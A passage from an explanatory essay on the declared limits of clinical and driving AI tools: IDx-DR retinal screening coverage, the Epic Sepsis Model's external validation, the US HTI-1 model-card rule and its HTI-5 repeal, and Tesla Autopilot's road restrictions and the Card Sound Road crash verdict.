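Refusing the badly blurred photographs sends 100 people to a specialist and avoids 35 wrong answers, or about one for every three referrals. Refusing the slightly blurred ones as well sends another 200 people and avoids only 20, or one for every ten. Whether that is worthwhile depends on whether the errors are missed cases or false alarms. A patient whose disease is missed can lose their sight, while a false alarm leads to an eye examination that people with diabetes should have regularly anyway.

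A buyer needs to know both a device's error rate and its coverage, the share of cases for which it gives a result, because a device that gave results for only the easiest tenth of cases could have an excellent error rate. *Accuracy of Autonomous Artificial Intelligence-Based Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Real-Life Clinical Practice* reports that two specialists agreed with all 795 of IDx-DR's findings of no retinopathy. But the researchers had first removed 209 of the 1,350 patients because the device could not read their images, so coverage was about 85%.

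### A good photograph of the wrong patient

The quality check assesses photographs, but most of the label's exclusions concern facts that a photograph does not show. A retinal photograph of a patient who is pregnant, or who noticed floaters yesterday, can be in focus, and the software would then return an ordinary result.

In *AI-Human Hybrid Workflow Enhances Teleophthalmology for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*, Dow, Khan and colleagues describe a patient who had a blocked vein in the retina but no diabetic retinopathy. The device reported more than mild retinopathy, an error that at least pointed the patient towards a specialist.

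Clinics have to check for these exclusions themselves, much as the fictional bank checked applicants' employment before releasing a score. They could use a short form to ask about symptoms, pregnancy and past eye treatment, and get the patient's age and diagnoses from their records. The exclusions based on symptoms are the hardest to enforce, because the clinic depends on the patient to mention them.

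The quality check can fail too. In an Indian study of another system, *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings*, a human grader judged the images of 50 of 686 eyes unreadable; 21 of those eyes had cataracts. The AI system graded 682 of the 686. This near-perfect coverage was a bad sign, because it included at least 46 eyes whose images the human grader had judged unreadable.

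### What happened in ordinary clinics

The best-known early field study concerned a different system, built by Google. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics in Thailand. They found that the system's threshold for image quality was hard to meet in the nurses' working conditions. Nurses often had to photograph dozens of patients quickly in poor light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of the images, according to Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests*. Clinics told patients whose images were rejected to come back, which was difficult for people who could not take another day off work. On slow connections, each image took 60 to 90 seconds to upload, which also limited how many people a clinic could screen.

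A later Thai study of 7,651 patients, *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, measured 94.7% accuracy for vision-threatening retinopathy. However, 8% to 39% of images still failed the quality thresholds and were rejected, according to Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy*.

IDx-DR had similar trouble in California. Stanford University introduced it at seven clinics that did not use eye drops, and the device could not read the photographs from 446 of 1,222 visits (36.5%). It rejected all four photographs from a visit if any one was bad. If each photograph had an independent 90% chance of passing, all four would pass only 0.9⁴ ≈ 66% of the time. A retina specialist could interpret the photographs from 88% of the rejected visits.

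Dow and colleagues also compared the device with a full eye examination in 80 patients. Its sensitivity was 95.5%, higher than in the trial, but its specificity was only 60.3%. The device had flagged an unusually large share of these 80 patients, which probably makes its specificity look lower than it was across all patients.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) report in *Targeted Interventions Lead to Quality Improvement in Year 2* that the share of readable visits at Stanford rose from 62.3% to 71.2% after the programme retrained operators and tracked how clinics used their cameras. Eye drops seem to help more than these changes. In the US study that the American Academy of Ophthalmology summarises, 61.9% of patients under 70 had readable photographs without drops, and 93.5% did once staff gave drops to those who needed them. Among older patients, the share rose from 31.0% to 85.3%.

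The label says some patients may need drops, but it does not require clinics to offer them. Stanford could therefore use the right camera, train its staff and still get much lower coverage than the trial's 96.1%. A more useful label would give coverage with and without drops, so a clinic could estimate how many patients it would have to refer.

Declining to give a result protects patients only if someone else then examines them. Retinal Physician cites a randomised trial in which every young person offered AI screening on the spot completed an eye examination, compared with 22% of those who received an ordinary referral. If patients with unreadable photographs followed up on referrals at a similar rate, most would not be examined.

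### When doctors go outside the label

US doctors may generally use an authorised device on patients outside its label if they judge this appropriate, which is called off-label use. The manufacturer generally cannot promote such uses, so the label restricts the company more than the doctor.

The 2018 indications, for example, refer only to "adults", although the trial enrolled people aged 22 and over. The maker's current label gives that age explicitly. Stanford screened patients from the age of 18. Dow and colleagues write that they chose their criteria to comply with the FDA label, so Stanford seems to have misunderstood the label rather than decided to go beyond it. Most people would call a 19-year-old an adult, so "aged 22 or over" is much harder to misread.

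Some evidence supports testing younger patients. Dow and colleagues cite a study of 310 people under 21 in which IDx-DR had a sensitivity of 85.7% and a specificity of 79.3%. The sensitivity is close to the trial's, but the lower specificity means about twice as many false alarms among healthy patients. A doctor might reasonably accept the extra false alarms for a teenager who would otherwise miss an eye examination. The same argument is much weaker in pregnancy, because a negative result normally means waiting 12 months and the disease may advance long before then.

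### What labels disclose about the people tested

When the FDA authorised IDx-DR, it also set rules for later devices of the same type. The label must give the device's performance with confidence intervals and describe the patients and clinics in the study. These rules do not cover clinical software outside device review. Buyers can use the description to spot gaps, such as the trial's main analysis including only 12 Asian participants out of 819, far too few to estimate accuracy for Asian patients. In Stanford's programme, where the proportion of East Asian patients was more than 20 times the trial's, Dow and colleagues found no significant link between race and whether the device disagreed with the specialists' examinations.

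A system can perform differently in different populations. *Barriers and Enablers Influencing the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence* describes an Australian study of a system trained on images from a Chinese population. The system's specificity was lower for Aboriginal Australians than for other Australians.

Buyers of other eye-screening systems often have less information. Retinal Physician reports that work for the UK National Screening Committee found most commercial systems lacked comparative accuracy data from diverse populations. Fewer than 20% of public retinal image datasets include patient demographics, so a developer that relies on the others may be unable to describe the patients in its training data. A comparison of seven algorithms on US veterans found sensitivities from 51% to 86%, but the publication did not name the algorithms, so buyers cannot use the results to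 choose between them. A later English study named all eight systems it tested on 201,438 screening visits. Among people with no visible retinopathy, the systems' false alarm rates ranged from 4.3% to 61.4%.

The FDA proposed broader advice for AI devices in January 2025. *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices* (Al-Faruque, 2025) describes a 67-page draft that covers the whole life of a device, including its user interface, risk management and data management. The draft recommends that labels explain a model's data, performance and known limitations, and it includes an example model card. An FDA agenda placed the final version on its B-list, the lower of two priority levels, and *FDA AI-Enabled Device Software Guidance* (Chen, 2026) still described the document as a draft in May 2026. Even final FDA guidance does not bind manufacturers, unlike the labelling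 rules for retinal screening devices.

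## Hospital prediction tools: the sepsis alert and a US rule made and repealed

The FDA reviewed IDx-DR's label, but many prediction tools in American hospitals fall outside device review and reach doctors as features of patient-record software. One of the most widely used is the Epic Sepsis Model, from Epic Systems, a large supplier of that software.

Sepsis is an extreme response to infection that damages the patient's organs. It leads to an estimated 1.7 million adult hospital stays a year in the US. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites research in which each hour's delay in treatment was associated with a 4% increase in mortality, so a reliable early warning would be valuable. Epic's model calculates a risk score from information in the patient's record and updates it throughout the stay. The hospital chooses a threshold, and the software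 can alert staff when a patient's score reaches it.

### The test at Michigan Medicine

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Andrew Wong and colleagues tested the model on 27,697 adults who had 38,455 stays at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system, between December 2018 and October 2019. The test was an external validation, meaning that the model had been built without data from these patients.

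The model's AUC was 0.63 (0.5 is no better than guessing), while Epic's own figures ranged from 0.76 to 0.83. The researchers also counted what would happen at a threshold of 6, which was within Epic's recommended range.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis (2,552 stays) | 843 | 1,709 |
| No sepsis (35,903 stays) | 6,128 | 29,775 |

The model missed 67% of the sepsis cases. It flagged 18% of all hospital stays, but only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis, so doctors would have to examine about eight flagged patients to find one case. An alert is most useful when doctors have not yet noticed the problem. The model flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics promptly, or 7% of all sepsis cases.

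A low score was almost uninformative, because about 95% of the patients the model did not flag were free of sepsis, compared with 93% of all patients.

Epic told reporters that the researchers had taken a hypothetical approach and left out the tuning that a hospital must do before it uses the model on real patients. Tuning could mean lowering the threshold, so that the model missed fewer sepsis cases at Michigan Medicine but flagged more stays than the 18% it did. This would not have changed the AUC, which covers every possible threshold. Tuning could also mean refitting the model to the hospital's own patients, which can raise the AUC. But version 1 had fixed coefficients, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, so the lack of tuning does not explain the AUC of 0.63.

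Epic was right that hospitals should prepare before switching on such a model, but *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* notes that health systems commonly introduce sepsis tools without testing them on their own patients.

### Why results differ between hospitals

Some other researchers got better results than Michigan's, and some got worse. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, external validations of version 1 produced AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. *Transforming sepsis management* attributes the uneven performance of sepsis models to differences in patients, medical practice and data quality. It adds that the figures depend heavily on how common sepsis is in the data and how researchers define it.

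The definition matters because no single test proves that a patient has sepsis. Researchers may identify cases from diagnoses in billing records, or from signs of infection combined with signs of organ failure, and these methods pick out different patients. A model trained on one definition will appear to miss cases when researchers evaluate it with another.

The way doctors treat patients can affect the score. The inputs to version 2 of Epic's model include the medicines and procedures a patient has already received. If doctors at one hospital start antibiotics at the first suspicion of infection, the score may rise partly because the doctors are already worried. The model would then look accurate in a test but give them little new information. At a hospital where doctors treat later, the same patient could get a lower score.

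The method of counting also affects how many false alarms are reported. Many researchers judge the model by each patient's highest score during the stay. Suppose a patient without sepsis has a 3% chance of reaching the threshold on any one day, and the days are independent. The chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.97² ≈ 6% over a two-day stay and 1 − 0.97¹⁰ ≈ 26% over ten days. A hospital with longer stays would therefore report more false alarms from the same model.

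Epic released version 2 in November 2022. Each hospital trains the model on its own data, which should reduce the mismatch between the patients it was trained on and those it assesses. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested it on 227,091 stays at four US health systems and found AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92. These are far higher than Michigan's 0.63, although differences between the hospitals and methods make the size of the improvement uncertain.

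Even so, performance varied a lot between institutions, most alerts were false, and the alerts placed a heavy burden on staff. As with eye screening in primary care, a model that distinguishes well between patients with and without a condition can still produce mostly false alarms when few patients have it. The researchers advise hospitals to test version 2 locally, plan how staff will handle false alarms, and find ways to silence some alerts.

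### A statement of limits for the sepsis model

These results would support a statement like this:

> Version 1 of the Epic Sepsis Model estimates the risk that an adult in hospital will develop sepsis. Staff may treat a score of 6 or more as a reason to examine the patient. They should not treat a lower score as evidence against sepsis, or delay tests or antibiotics because of it. In a test on 38,455 stays at Michigan Medicine in 2018 and 2019, the model failed to flag 67% of sepsis cases, and 88% of the patients it flagged did not have sepsis. Its accuracy at other hospitals has ranged from no better than chance to good. Before switching on alerts, a hospital should therefore test the model on its own recent patients and choose a threshold from the results. These figures do not apply to version 2, which each hospital trains on its own data. A hospital that uses version 2 should measure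 its missed cases and false alarms every year, and after any change in how staff record or treat sepsis.

The warning about low scores matters most, because a false alarm takes up staff time, but a doctor reassured by a low score may leave an ill patient untreated. Software can't enforce this warning, but the hospital can enforce the rule about local testing by keeping the alerts switched off until a committee has seen the results.

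### The 2024 rule

In 2024 the US government adopted a rule, known as HTI-1, that could have given such a statement to every hospital that used the model. The rule added requirements for prediction tools (ONC, 2024). It came from the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), the part of the federal health department that certifies health-record software. Certification is voluntary, but more than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians use certified products, according to Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

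From January 2025, developers of certified software had to give users 31 "source attributes" for each predictive tool they supplied, in effect a compulsory model card. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), an essay on the rule and its repeal, explains that the attributes identified a tool's developer and funder, the purpose and patients it was meant for, and the risks and limitations already known. They also covered the training data, how well the tool had performed in validation, and how the developer would maintain and monitor it. According to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), developers had to provide this information in plain language but could place it behind a menu or a link.

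Developers also had to analyse and reduce each tool's risks. According to Healthcare IT News' *ONC inks final health IT certification rule*, the analysis had to cover validity, reliability, robustness, fairness, intelligibility, safety, security and privacy.

The regulation, which ONC reproduces in its guide *Decision support interventions* (2024), had a category called "cautioned out-of-scope use" with two fields. The first was for tasks, situations or populations for which the developer cautioned against using the tool. The second was for known risks, inappropriate settings or uses, and known limitations. For the sepsis model, the first field would contain the warning against ruling out sepsis because of a low score. The second would include the 67% of cases missed at Michigan and the wide range of results elsewhere.

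Two examples from the California Department of Justice (2026) suggest what else developers could have written there. In one, hospitals and insurers chose patients for extra care with an algorithm that estimated medical need from past healthcare costs. Black patients had less access to care, so they tended to cost less, and the algorithm underestimated how ill they were. A developer could have warned users not to use a cost-based score to compare patients' medical needs.

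In the other example, the University of California San Francisco reported bias in a model that predicted which patients would miss appointments. Clinics used the predictions to double-book, and people from poor and marginalised groups shared their slots more often than others. The main problem was the decision to double-book. A useful entry would have included instructions to use the predictions for sending reminders or arranging transport, and not for double-booking.

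HTI-1 required developers to disclose the limitations they knew about, but not to look for others. A developer that had never tested its tool on pregnant patients, for example, could fill in the limitations field with a vague sentence like those on many public model cards.

### Tools outside the rule

The full list of attributes applied only to tools that derive relationships from training data, under the definition quoted in C&M Health Law's *Taking a Closer Look at ONC's AI Transparency Regulations* (2024). An alert based on a fixed rule written by experts, such as a warning when temperature and heart rate both pass set limits, needed a shorter list.

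A larger gap was that the rule's coverage depended on who supplied the tool. According to Mondaq's *ONC Final Rule on Health Data Technology and Interoperability Focuses on AI*, even large language models would probably fall under the rule if they supported decisions, but only if the developer of the certified software supplied them. If a hospital bought a sepsis alert from another company or built its own, the software's developer did not have to provide attributes for it, even when the alert was displayed through the same record software.

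ONC also dropped a proposal to require the software to show when another company's attributes were unavailable. A doctor could therefore see two risk scores on one screen, one with 31 attributes available and the other with none, with no indication of the difference.

With version 2 of the sepsis model, each hospital trains a model that exists only there. Epic can describe how hospitals train it and how well it has worked at other sites, but the most useful figure for a hospital is how well its own model performs, and Epic doesn't have that figure unless the hospital measures it.

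### The repeal

In December 2025, less than a year after the requirements took effect, the office proposed removing all the source attributes and the duty to manage risks. The proposal, HTI-5, would have cut 34 of the certification programme's 60 criteria. The final version cuts 14 and revises seven, according to *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026). The final rule still removes the model cards.

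ONC published the final rule on 28 October 2026. Most of it takes effect on 28 December and a few provisions on 1 January, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a report to Congress by GAO, the government's audit office.

In the proposal, ASTP/ONC (2025), as the office then called itself, gave four reasons for removing the cards, besides a presidential order to review rules that might hold back American AI. Software developers had told the office that most clinical users lacked the time or technical background to engage with the attributes while treating patients. The office added that it had no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had opened, recorded or changed an attribute, or that the requirements had led anyone to remove a poor algorithm or test one on local data.

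The office also concluded that the expected benefits were not materialising. In 2024 it had estimated that better information would lead hospitals to choose more sensitive sepsis models, saving up to $3 billion over ten years. It had since found no research showing that the attributes improved how hospitals evaluated or used AI.

Another reason was that developers of certified software had to meet requirements that other companies selling similar tools did not, and the office lacked the authority to regulate those companies. Finally, developers had said the requirements were burdensome and held back innovation.

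Nonalgorithmic describes the final rule's reasons similarly: clinicians rarely opened the cards during care, the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule.

The health department expects HTI-5 to save $1.55 billion. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) describes this as the present value of saving $108.1 million a year forever, discounted at 7% ($108.1 million ÷ 0.07 ≈ $1.54 billion). The estimate covers every change in the rule, so it doesn't show how much the model cards cost. It also doesn't show how much hospitals will spend to get the same information themselves.

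### Did anyone read the cards?

A large majority of commenters opposed removing the cards, according to Nonalgorithmic. Some argued that the office had looked for the wrong readers, because the cards mainly served the people who choose, approve and monitor a hospital's tools. The American Medical Informatics Association, for example, writes in its *Public Comments on the Proposed Rule* (2026) that health systems request and review model cards when they consider adopting AI, and use them to decide what guidance to give staff. A nurse who never opens a card still benefits if a committee has read it and rejected a bad tool.

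California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, reached a similar conclusion from an inquiry the state began in 2022. Many of the hospitals it questioned said they relied on vendors' assurances that the tools were ethical and unbiased, and had little insight into how vendors had built them.

ASTP/ONC's evidence that nobody used the cards is weak. Its claim about busy clinicians relies on a letter from the EHR Association, a trade group for the companies that had to write the cards. Otherwise, the office relies on a lack of public evidence that the cards were used. Little such evidence would exist even if the cards were popular, because records of who opened a card are in the software's logs, which hospitals and vendors have no particular reason to publish. AMIA asked how the office had searched and pointed out that the requirements had been in force for less than a year. A hospital that had bought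 its sepsis tool in 2022 might not have needed to choose another in that time.

The office did mention administrators, however, so it had considered some readers away from the bedside. Its critics offered more evidence that people wanted the information than that they used it. AMIA cites an American Medical Association survey in which 78% of physicians rated information on how an AI tool's performance is monitored as useful, and 72% said the same of performance and validation data. The California Department of Justice cites a survey by the Coalition for Health AI, a partnership of health systems and technology companies, in which about 90% of more than 150 responses from members rated transparency as important. But people can value such information without ever reading it. AMIA concedes that physicians may not always look, but says they would be more likely to distrust a tool if they couldn't.

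The office could have done much to settle the matter by asking the purchasing committees of 60 randomly chosen hospitals whether a source attribute had ever affected a decision. If all 60 had said no, the 3/*n* rule would put the share of all hospitals that would answer yes below about 5%, and the case for repeal would have been much stronger. Ten yes answers would have shown that the claim that nobody used the attributes was false. Neither ASTP/ONC's proposal nor the comments from AMIA and California report such a survey.

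The Michigan study partly supports both sides. If HTI-1 had been in force in 2018, the sepsis model's card could truthfully have given Epic's AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, which would have reassured a committee that read only this figure. Researchers found the lower figure by testing the model on local patients, so the office had grounds to doubt that disclosure alone would lead to better choices. But the card also had to cover external validation, and a committee that found no independent test there would have had good reason to run its own before switching on the alerts.

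The evidence supports moving the cards out of clinicians' way more than abolishing them. ONC could have dropped the requirement to display attributes inside the record software and had developers file them in a public register. AMIA suggested public repositories to make cards easier to compare. Developers had already done the initial work, as AMIA noted, so the remaining cost was mostly in keeping the cards and tools up to date.

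The complaint about unequal treatment is stronger. As with voluntary model cards, a company that discloses its tool's weaknesses can lose sales to a competitor that does not. ONC could not impose the same requirement on the competitor, so it could treat the two equally only by removing the requirement. The California Department of Justice objected to this "lowest common denominator" approach and argued that standards for certified products influence the whole industry. Hospitals do lose useful information through the repeal, because a card for one of two competing tools is better than none.

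The EHR Association (2026) welcomed the final rule, saying that ONC had adopted a number of its recommendations. The American College of Physicians had warned that the proposals as a whole risked shifting liability to physicians. ACP (2026) asked for doctors to help develop such policies. A doctor who relies on a score but cannot find out its limits has some reason to share the concern about liability.

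### What remains after 28 December

The FDA will still review tools that count as medical devices, but Nonalgorithmic notes that many decision tools inside health records don't qualify as devices. AMIA adds that recent FDA guidance has removed more of this software from the agency's oversight. ONC's argument that the cards overlapped with the FDA's work therefore fails for tools that have no label other than the card.

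The federal nondiscrimination rule under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act requires healthcare providers to make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools whose inputs measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability. This duty is much narrower than checking whether a tool works. A sepsis model that missed two thirds of cases in every group would raise no obvious problem under the rule. Hospitals also need to know a tool's inputs to comply, and the California Department of Justice argues that losing the cards will make this much harder.

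Hospitals can still demand the information when they buy. Nonalgorithmic recommends writing the 31 attributes into the purchase contract and requesting them again with every model update. A large hospital group can probably insist on this, but a small rural hospital has less bargaining power and may have nobody who can interpret the information. AMIA also warns that once functions are no longer required, developers may sell them as extras that smaller providers can't afford.

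By the time of California's letter, 36 health systems, including Kaiser Permanente, had adopted the Coalition for Health AI's voluntary model card in some form. A common format means each hospital doesn't have to write its own list of questions. But a vendor whose tool has a high miss rate can decline to fill in the card, and only customers who refuse to buy without one can put pressure on the vendor.

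Hospitals will also have to do the monitoring, since the federal certification programme no longer requires developers to manage the risks of their predictive tools. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to keep records of the alerts that staff override and the outputs they reverse. Its example is a Medicare pilot that uses AI to help decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests. Clinicians who reviewed the requests then approved more than half of the rest, which raised the approval rate to 84%. Outsiders learned this only because the government had kept records that a lawsuit could uncover.

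For a sepsis model, a record of overridden alerts would leave out the cases the model missed. At Michigan, it would have included the 6,128 false alarms but none of the 1,709 patients with sepsis who never triggered an alert. To find such patients, a hospital has to start from everyone who turned out to have sepsis and check what the model had predicted for each one.

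## Driver assistance used on roads it was not designed for

A car can usually identify the kind of road it is on from its satellite receiver and map, so carmakers can enforce some limits that other developers can only write down. Hospital software, for example, cannot detect whether a doctor has taken a low sepsis score as a reason to wait. Tesla's manual for Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, limited use to certain kinds of road, but Tesla let drivers switch the system on elsewhere.

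### The operational design domain

A driving system's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which it is designed to function. The term is defined in J3016, a standard from the engineering association SAE. As quoted in BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), the definition covers limits on surroundings, geography and time of day, as well as traffic or road features that must be present or absent. Conditions that are normal for one system can be outside another's domain. In ASAM's *OpenODD Concept Paper*, a slow urban shuttle has to cope with pedestrians and cyclists, while a motorway system may need only a divided four-lane road in dry weather.

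SAE also sorts driving systems into levels. A Level 2 system steers and controls the speed, but the driver must watch the road at all times. A Level 3 system drives within its domain and alerts the driver to take over when necessary. A Level 4 system needs no driver within its domain, and a Level 5 system would work everywhere. iTeh Standards' *Road Vehicles* describes an international standard for specifying domains. The standard applies mainly to Levels 3 and 4.

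A specification for a fictional Level 2 motorway system might look like this:

| Condition | Inside the domain | How the car can check |
|---|---|---|
| Road type | Divided motorways without junctions or pedestrians | Satellite position and map |
| Speed | Up to 80 mph | Speedometer |
| Weather | Dry or light rain, no snow or ice | Cameras, wiper speed, wheel slip |
| Light | Daylight, or night with headlights on | Light sensor, headlight switch |
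| Lane markings | Visible on both sides | Cameras |

The specification also has to cover what the system does when its intended operating conditions no longer hold. According to guidance from the University of York, an autonomous vehicle should detect this and move to a safe state, either by handing control back to a human driver or by reaching a "minimum risk condition", for example by stopping at the roadside. A Level 2 system can also refuse to switch on, much as the eye-screening device rejects a blurred photograph, but it shouldn't simply switch off in the middle of a bend.

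At 70 mph a car travels about 313 metres in ten seconds, so if a driver needs ten seconds to take over safely, the system has to recognise the limit of its intended use from that far away. This is easy at the end of a motorway, which is on the map, but the system has to detect a bank of fog from reduced visibility in its camera images. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), from the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), concerns an inquiry into a suspected failure of Tesla's Full Self-Driving software to detect poor visibility and warn the driver. The inquiry covered nine crashes and about 2.4 million Teslas equipped with Full Self-Driving, a more ambitious package than Autopilot.

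### What the manual excluded and the car allowed

Autopilot is a Level 2 system that combines cruise control, which keeps a distance from the car in front, with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. In the manual for the 2019 Model S, Tesla described Autosteer as "intended for use only on highways and limited-access roads" with a fully attentive driver. Tesla also stated that these roads should have a centre divider and clear lane markings, and that Autosteer was unlikely to work as intended on hills, on sharp curves or near toll booths.

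The car nevertheless let drivers use Autopilot on two-lane county roads, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). Tesla did prevent drivers from using Autosteer with a seatbelt unfastened, a door open or the headlights off, or above 90 mph.

When the car was not on a highway or limited-access road, Autopilot restricted its speed to 45 mph. Tesla could therefore check for the main limit in its manual, but used that check to slow the car down rather than to keep Autosteer off.

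### What the crash investigators found

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and recommends changes, but cannot order them. After a fatal Autopilot crash in 2016, it recommended that six carmakers limit the use of their Level 2 systems to the conditions the systems were designed for. Tesla did not respond, according to the Florida court's order, and later argued that NHTSA, which can require recalls, had rejected the recommendation.

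NHTSA opened an investigation in August 2021, after Teslas on Autopilot repeatedly hit emergency vehicles parked at the scenes of earlier crashes. NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022) covers 16 crashes into emergency and road maintenance vehicles. All 16 happened on controlled-access highways, the type of road Tesla intended Autosteer for, so blocking Autosteer on other roads would not have prevented any of them.

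In the crashes with video, the driver could have seen the scene ahead for an average of eight seconds before impact. In all eleven crashes with more detailed data, the car had detected the driver's hands on the wheel, but no driver took evasive action between two and five seconds before impact. Tesla checked for attention by measuring force on the steering wheel, which a driver can hold while looking at a phone.

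NHTSA also examined 106 crashes of various kinds in detail. In about half, the main factor was the driver doing too little or reacting badly. In about a quarter, it was the use of Autopilot in conditions that the manual warned about, such as roads other than limited-access highways, or rain, snow and ice. Preventing drivers from using Autopilot in those conditions might therefore have helped in up to a quarter of these crashes, though they may not be typical because NHTSA selected them for study.

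NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) reports that the agency had reviewed 956 crashes by the time it closed the investigation in April 2024.

| NHTSA's finding | Crashes |
|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit something, and an attentive driver could have avoided or softened the impact | 211 |
| The Tesla lost grip, for example on a wet road, and left the road | 145 |
| The driver turned off Autosteer by accident, and the Tesla left the road | 111 |
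| Set aside: too little data, another vehicle at fault, Autopilot not in use, or unrelated | 489 |

Thirteen of the 211 frontal crashes were fatal, killing 14 people. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports how long the hazard was visible in 109 of the frontal crashes. It was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of them and at least ten seconds in 19.

NHTSA concluded that Tesla had combined a weak check on drivers' attention with a system that placed few limits on how they used it, and called the company an "industry outlier". It also criticised the name Autopilot for suggesting that the driver is not in control, while other carmakers tended to use words like "assist". Autosteer also switched off when drivers adjusted the steering, which could discourage them from being involved in the driving. Competitors' systems paused and then resumed.

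These counts do not show whether people crash more often with Autopilot than without it. Tesla mostly receives data on crashes in which airbags or similar devices deploy, and airbags deploy in only 18% of crashes reported to US police. NHTSA therefore could not establish a reliable crash rate. It based its case on how the crashes happened, and the data on visible hazards are good evidence of that.

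### The recall

On 12 December 2023 Tesla recalled all 2,031,220 US vehicles with Autopilot. It accepted in its filing that the system's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". Tesla's remedy was a software update. According to the recall notice quoted by the news site Teslarati, the update added checks on drivers who used Autosteer outside controlled-access highways or approached traffic lights and stop signs. Drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention would lose access to Autosteer. Tesla still did not restrict Autosteer to the roads it was designed for.

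Tesla had updated 2,007,492 of the recalled vehicles, or 98.8%, by the January 2026 filing in NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). These figures do not measure whether the update changed how people drove.

NHTSA had early doubts about the recall remedy and opened a new inquiry into it in April 2024, on the day it closed the old one. Its *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes after the update and notes that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. A driver determined to use Autosteer on a county road is unlikely to opt in to a feature that makes this harder.

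### The crash on Card Sound Road

Card Sound Road in Key Largo, Florida, is an undivided two-lane rural road with several curves and almost no lighting. People often walk along or park beside it. On the night of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving there in a 2019 Tesla Model S with Autopilot on. He pressed the accelerator, overriding the 45 mph restriction, and reached 62 mph, but the car kept steering.

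McGee then dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran through a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The Tahoe struck two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo. McGee later said he would have seen the junction from at least 1,000 feet away if he had been looking. A car travelling at 62 mph covers that distance in about 11 seconds.

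The Tesla detected the stop sign, the Tahoe and a pedestrian, but it sounded no alarm and did not brake. Tesla later said the detection came from a background mode that collected data for future features and could not control the car.

In the three months McGee had owned the car, Autopilot had warned him many times and locked him out 23 times for inattention. Each lockout lasted only until the next drive, so he would often pull over, shift into park and back into drive, and switch Autopilot on again, which took two and a half minutes on average. On his last trip, he had already had one lockout and was one warning away from a second lockout.

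### What each side argued about the warning

Benavides Leon's estate and Angulo sued Tesla, claiming that the design was defective and the warnings were inadequate. They argued that the manual was hard to reach because it existed only on the car's touchscreen, and that Tesla's marketing contradicted it. For example, Tesla had said in a video that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons". The advertising for one of the mushroom apps also contradicted the app's disclaimer. There was no evidence that McGee had seen the Tesla video, but he testified that he thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" that would avoid crashes.

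Tesla replied that its warnings were clear and repeated, and that everyone knows the danger of driving without looking. It also said that McGee had never read the manual, so better wording would have made no difference. Under Florida law this is often a complete defence, because an inadequate warning generally cannot have caused an injury if the user never read it. The exception is when the manufacturer is responsible for the user not reading it.

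In June 2025, Judge Beth Bloom rejected Tesla's description of the danger. She wrote that the question was whether the danger of relying on Autopilot to avoid a collision was obvious. She wrote that reasonable people could disagree about this, and left the question to a jury.

The parties also disagreed about whether Tesla should have blocked Autopilot on Card Sound Road. Alan Moore, an engineer who testified for the victims, said that the car had the map data needed to do this and that Tesla chose not to use it for that purpose. The judge noted evidence that at least two other manufacturers already confined their systems to suitable roads. In a motion after the trial, Tesla (2025) argued that only one 2019 car, the Cadillac CT-6, did so, while more than 70 models offered driver assistance. Tesla considered the Cadillac's system a different kind because it let drivers take their hands off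 the wheel.

A block might not have prevented the crash. The victims' experts accepted that it would not have stopped McGee from accelerating, and Moore acknowledged that McGee could have crashed without Autopilot. Other drivers had run the same stop sign in ordinary cars. Moore reasoned that people who have to steer for themselves are more likely to look at the road. This is plausible, because a car without Autosteer soon drifts out of its lane if nobody is looking, but it can't be tested for a single crash. Moore also proposed a one-week lockout, which addressed McGee's habits more directly. Tesla has since introduced suspensions of that length.

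### The verdict and the appeal

In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett. It put the victims' losses at $129 million, so Tesla's part was

0.33 × $129 million ≈ $42.6 million.

The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, bringing the total to about $243 million. Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supported" it (Claims Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026).

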